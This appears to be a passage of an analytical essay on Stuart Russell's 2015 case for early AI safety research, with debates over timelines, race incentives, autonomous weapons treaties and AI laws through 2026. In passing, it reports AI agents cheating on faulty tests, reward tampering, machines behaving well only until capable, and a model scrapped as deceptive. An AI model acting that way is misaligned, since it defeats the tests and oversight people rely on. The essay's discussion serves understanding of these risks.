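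CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes Russell as asking only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", not a proof. The research priorities paper likewise argues that a "non-negligible" probability of building human-level AI is enough to justify a modest investment in safety, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires.

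Insurance is a slightly misleading comparison, because it pays out after a fire and does nothing to prevent one. Safety research is more like a smoke alarm. It is worth buying if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 10 in 10,000 chance of burning down, and a $30 alarm cuts this to 8 in 10,000. Then Δp is 0.0002 and the alarm is worth $60, twice its price.

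The institute awarded roughly $7 million in AI grants in July 2015. With L as the death of all 7.3 billion people then alive, valued at a low $1 million each, the grants were worthwhile if they cut the risk of extinction by about one in a billion. A threshold this low should make a reader suspicious, because the same calculation would justify almost any project that someone could connect to human extinction, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion benefit from none. If talk of doom delays useful AI, as Atkinson worries, C is also much larger than the grants.

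The value of the work depends on how much it reduces p, the probability of disaster. If research cannot yet reduce the risk, that reduction, Δp, is zero and the work is worth nothing, however large p and L are.

### Could anyone do useful work so early?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made this objection in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he does not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." His technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant was that translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse, so people had to be learning in some very different way. He was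 still using the Mars comparison in March 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was more concerned about lost jobs.

Ng's comparison holds only if the problem would grow slowly and in plain view, as a population does. Russell's tipping point is a reason to doubt this. But Ng's main point, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, is harder to answer. A 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex illustrates it with Alan Turing, who might have advised people to lock up their punch cards if he had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945.

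The essay argues that early work is possible because some problems affect whole classes of machine, whatever their design. For example, any system that learns from a reward may find a way to tamper with it, and researchers can study this before anyone builds a dangerous system. The essay also warns that waiting for better systems could mislead researchers, because a machine might behave well only until it became capable enough to do otherwise. Even so, its author saw only about a 50% chance that useful work was already possible.

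Russell's reply was mostly about how long the work would take. He told GiveWell that the field lacked even a technical framework for studying the risk. He suggested a one- or two-week retreat for about a dozen researchers, after which it would take a few years to publish a framework and get some results. Government funders probably wouldn't pay for a full programme before then. He also knew how slowly attitudes changed. In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" and found that most people in the field had little interest in where their work was leading.

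Eleven years later, Ng's objection looks half right. The AI agents that cheated on faulty tests in Vaid's experiments behaved roughly as the essay had predicted machines that learn from rewards would, so early theorists did identify a real problem. But their solutions, including the games that Russell's group designed, have been less successful, and it is hard to say how much the early work has reduced the risk.

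### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 the argument about timing became a dispute over survey data. Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity.

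Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Etzioni had counted Russell's own answer as evidence against a view that Russell held. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore catastrophic risks from climate change. They added that Bostrom had put the question directly to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because predicting when advanced AI will arrive is different from judging its risks. Etzioni said of the substance that "time will tell", and he apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

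### The timing in December 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same general-purpose models also write software, translate and plan, a combination that Veloso had doubted anyone would achieve soon.

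AI also does part of the work of improving AI, which makes it less wise to hope that progress will run out of fuel. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the Riemann proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown.

In the interview with Whitworth, Russell doubted that large language models would lead to general intelligence. "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," he said, because developers had used up all the high-quality text. He called the evidence that AI helped even with routine programming "pretty mixed" and put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75%. He still expected general intelligence eventually, but hoped that a crash would bring "a decade of respite" in which to make the technology safe.

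He was wrong about the plateau. A shortage of text limits the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs no new human writing. A program that checks proofs, for example, can mark as many attempts as a company can afford. His doubt about general intelligence is harder to settle, since a model can prove great theorems and still fail at other things. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that a long-running Stanford study also concluded in November that scaling was reaching its limits.

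People still disagree widely about the timing. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI and its safety, that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI and that machines far more capable than any person will quickly follow.

The philosopher Williams is sceptical of such short timelines but argues that nobody can dismiss them as the work of charlatans, because many well-informed people take them seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records.

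People with short timelines expect superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, a range that only 7.5% of Etzioni's respondents chose. Russell expected it later, but his argument for starting early holds on his timeline too.

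## What Russell asked for, and the reply that training is not enough

In the Science interview, Russell looked to universities to start work on AI's risks early. According to Sophos News, he wanted students to learn to consider human values the way fusion researchers regard containment. He had made the same comparison in his 2014 comment for Edge, where he called value alignment an intrinsic part of AI.

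Russell wanted AI researchers to see a system with the wrong objective as bad engineering, just as physicists see a fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees. No solid wall can hold anything that hot, so many designs use magnetic fields to keep the hydrogen away from the walls. Physicists treat containment as part of the design rather than an ethical extra, because the reactor doesn't work without it.

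Russell carried out part of this recommendation himself in the 2020 fourth edition of his textbook with Norvig. They stopped assuming that designers can give a machine a complete and correct objective, and told students that the machine may have to act while unsure what people want.

But the comparison has a weakness. If the hot fuel touches the reactor wall, the fuel cools and the reaction stops, so the failure is immediate and falls mainly on the people running the machine. They would work on containment even if nobody had taught them to care about it. An AI system with the wrong objective can keep working and making money while other people bear the harm, as the town did when the factory took its water.

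Russell also described dangers that his remedy did not cover. According to Sophos News, he thought misalignment could come from competition between companies or countries for a technological advantage, or from a slow slide into dependence on machines that leaves people "enfeebled". Both could happen even if researchers understood the problem. A developer might still cut corners to beat a rival, and many people could each sensibly hand a task to a machine until nobody remembers how to do it.

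### Fifteen scholars reply

Seven weeks after the interview, Science printed *Acknowledging AI's dark side* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015), a letter about the special issue. Fifteen scholars at institutions in the United States, China, Britain, France and Spain wrote it. Most worked in philosophy or in the study of science and technology policy, and none listed a computer science department as an affiliation.

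They thought the special issue as a whole leaned towards optimism, and its table of contents supports them. They argued that the better training Russell recommended leaves in place the market and military incentives that decide which systems get built. They added that most of the people AI will affect have no say in its development. They concluded that people should be asking whether to slow AI down, a question that had been neglected in the emphasis on steering it well.

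A small model helps test the point about incentives. Two developers race for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If they work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If one hurries and the other is careful, the one that hurries wins 90% of the time. Each developer that hurries adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200. The table gives the average result for the first developer.

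| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| First developer hurries | 80 | 30 |

Each side gets 30 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither hurried. Both already know the exact risk, so more knowledge would not help them.

Training might also change what developers care about. Hurrying raises a developer's expected winnings by 40 and its expected loss by 5% of the loss it assigns to a disaster. A developer that put that loss above 800 would therefore choose to be careful. If training persuaded just one of the two, the chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 5%. But the careless developer would then win nine times out of ten, and investors would notice. So Didier and colleagues were right that training is not enough, though it isn't useless.

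By contrast, an expected penalty of slightly more than 30 for hurrying would make both developers careful whatever their values, and would leave both better off than before. Companies in a race therefore have a reason to want regulation, provided it binds their rivals too.

The scholars also point out that developers choose whose concerns count, which is easy to forget because Russell spoke of what humans care about. A machine could match its owner's wishes exactly and still harm everybody else. Training the owner's engineers does nothing for the people harmed unless those people also have some power over the owner.

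The letter is weaker on what should happen next. Someone has to impose the penalty on both developers, which is difficult when they are in different countries. Governments are the obvious candidates, but they also create the military incentives that worried the fifteen. Slowing AI could mean training fewer large systems, delaying their release or cutting public funding, and each would hurt different people. It would also delay any benefits from AI. Giving the public a say is a separate demand from slowing down, because voters who want new medicines or higher wages might choose to go faster.

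### Autonomous weapons

Russell had already gone well beyond calling for training on one subject, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He spoke about them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2015, three months before the interview appeared. In May he published a comment in Nature, "Take a stand on AI weapons". He wrote that such weapons would be feasible within years and urged AI researchers to take a position on them, as physicists had on nuclear weapons.

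On 28 July, eleven days after the interview, Russell and other AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, an arms race would be virtually inevitable, and that the weapons would be cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. Five weeks later, the fifteen scholars applied a similar argument about incentives to AI in general.

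Russell had good reason to treat weapons separately. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person by mistake, but it is also dangerous when it does exactly what its owner wants, and progress on value alignment won't fix that. The weapons were also close, because they needed only existing AI, as Sophos News pointed out. It said it hoped the UN process might lead to a ban "before they arrive".

Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

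Løvold (2026) plainly wants a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* gives a detailed account of how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, countries would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

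Stanciuc writes that a group of experts will report back in 2028. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that diplomats at the talks could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

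Governments can ban a weapon before anyone uses it widely, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people under the same convention. When talks there stalled on landmines, willing countries wrote a separate treaty in 1997. Løvold thinks that supporters of rules on AI weapons must now look outside the convention too. A separate treaty can make a weapon disreputable, but it binds only the countries that join, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

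Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI that same week, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

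China's published account is less specific and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

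Even Bessent's version of the agreement would permit most of what Russell wanted to ban. A general could approve an operation and send out a thousand drones that each choose their own targets. A human would have been involved in launching the operation, but nobody would have decided on the individual attacks.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Russell's public demands about AI in general grew much stronger after 2015. The January 2015 open letter had asked only for research. In March 2023 he signed another letter from the Future of Life Institute, calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

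Russell explained his reasons in the Observer the following month. Microsoft researchers had said GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, but when he asked one of them whether it had developed goals of its own, the researcher said they had no idea. Russell thought it irresponsible to release such a system to the world. He wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as other industries must with their products.

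No pause followed, and that July Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced a new AI company. One signatory's conduct proves little about the rest, but Didier and colleagues would have expected conduct like this. Someone can sincerely think that everyone should slow down and still not want to be the only one who does.

Russell also signed the institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has no time limit. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Russell said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is milder than the statement, which would require public support even for a system that every scientist considered safe.

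This second condition brings Russell close to agreeing with the fifteen scholars, who had complained that most people have no say. He has also adopted their argument about incentives. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the heads of the main companies understand the danger but cannot disarm alone because their investors would replace them, according to Leaders MENA's *Expert Warns AI Arms Race Threatens Humanity*. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that he looked to world leaders to act together.

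He made a similar point in May at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused the company's leaders of breaking their promise to keep it a non-profit, and they accused him of trying to hinder a rival. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) describes Russell as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he charged $5,000 an hour and testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. The fee is a reason to read his testimony with some care, but he had already listed competition among the dangers in 2015, long before he was paid to testify.

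Companies do sometimes give up a product for safety's sake, despite their incentives. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But OpenAI remained free to train the next model, and its rivals could carry on as before.

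In the same interview, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the conversation, explains that the word leads people to expect machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. If he is right, even a perfectly trained student could not make a system permanently safe before its release, and someone would have to keep checking it afterward.

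Russell's demands of 2023 and 2025 leave much the same gap as the scholars' letter, although the 2023 signatories said who should act and for how long. The 2025 statement has no enforcing body and no test for when a system is too close to superintelligence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

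In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But during Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The channel could help contain an accident, but it does nothing to slow the AI race. At the UN the same week, some world leaders called for slowing and coordinating the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute welcomed this but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

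### What is now law

Some milder demands have become law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). These powers come closest to what Russell wanted in 2023, because a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market. However, companies don't have to prove that a model is safe and get permission before they release it. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping anyone from training a more powerful system.

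California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. Both laws make problems harder to hide, but each company writes its own framework and so has a large say in how much risk to accept.

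New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers. In the race between two developers, the penalty had to cancel out nearly a third of the prize before either developer slowed down. The European maximum of 3% of revenue is at least fifteen times as large a share, but it is still small compared with what a company might expect to gain from winning.

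None of these laws pauses the training of AI systems, prohibits superintelligence or requires public support for developing it. No binding treaty meets the demand that Russell took to Geneva in 2015, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes.
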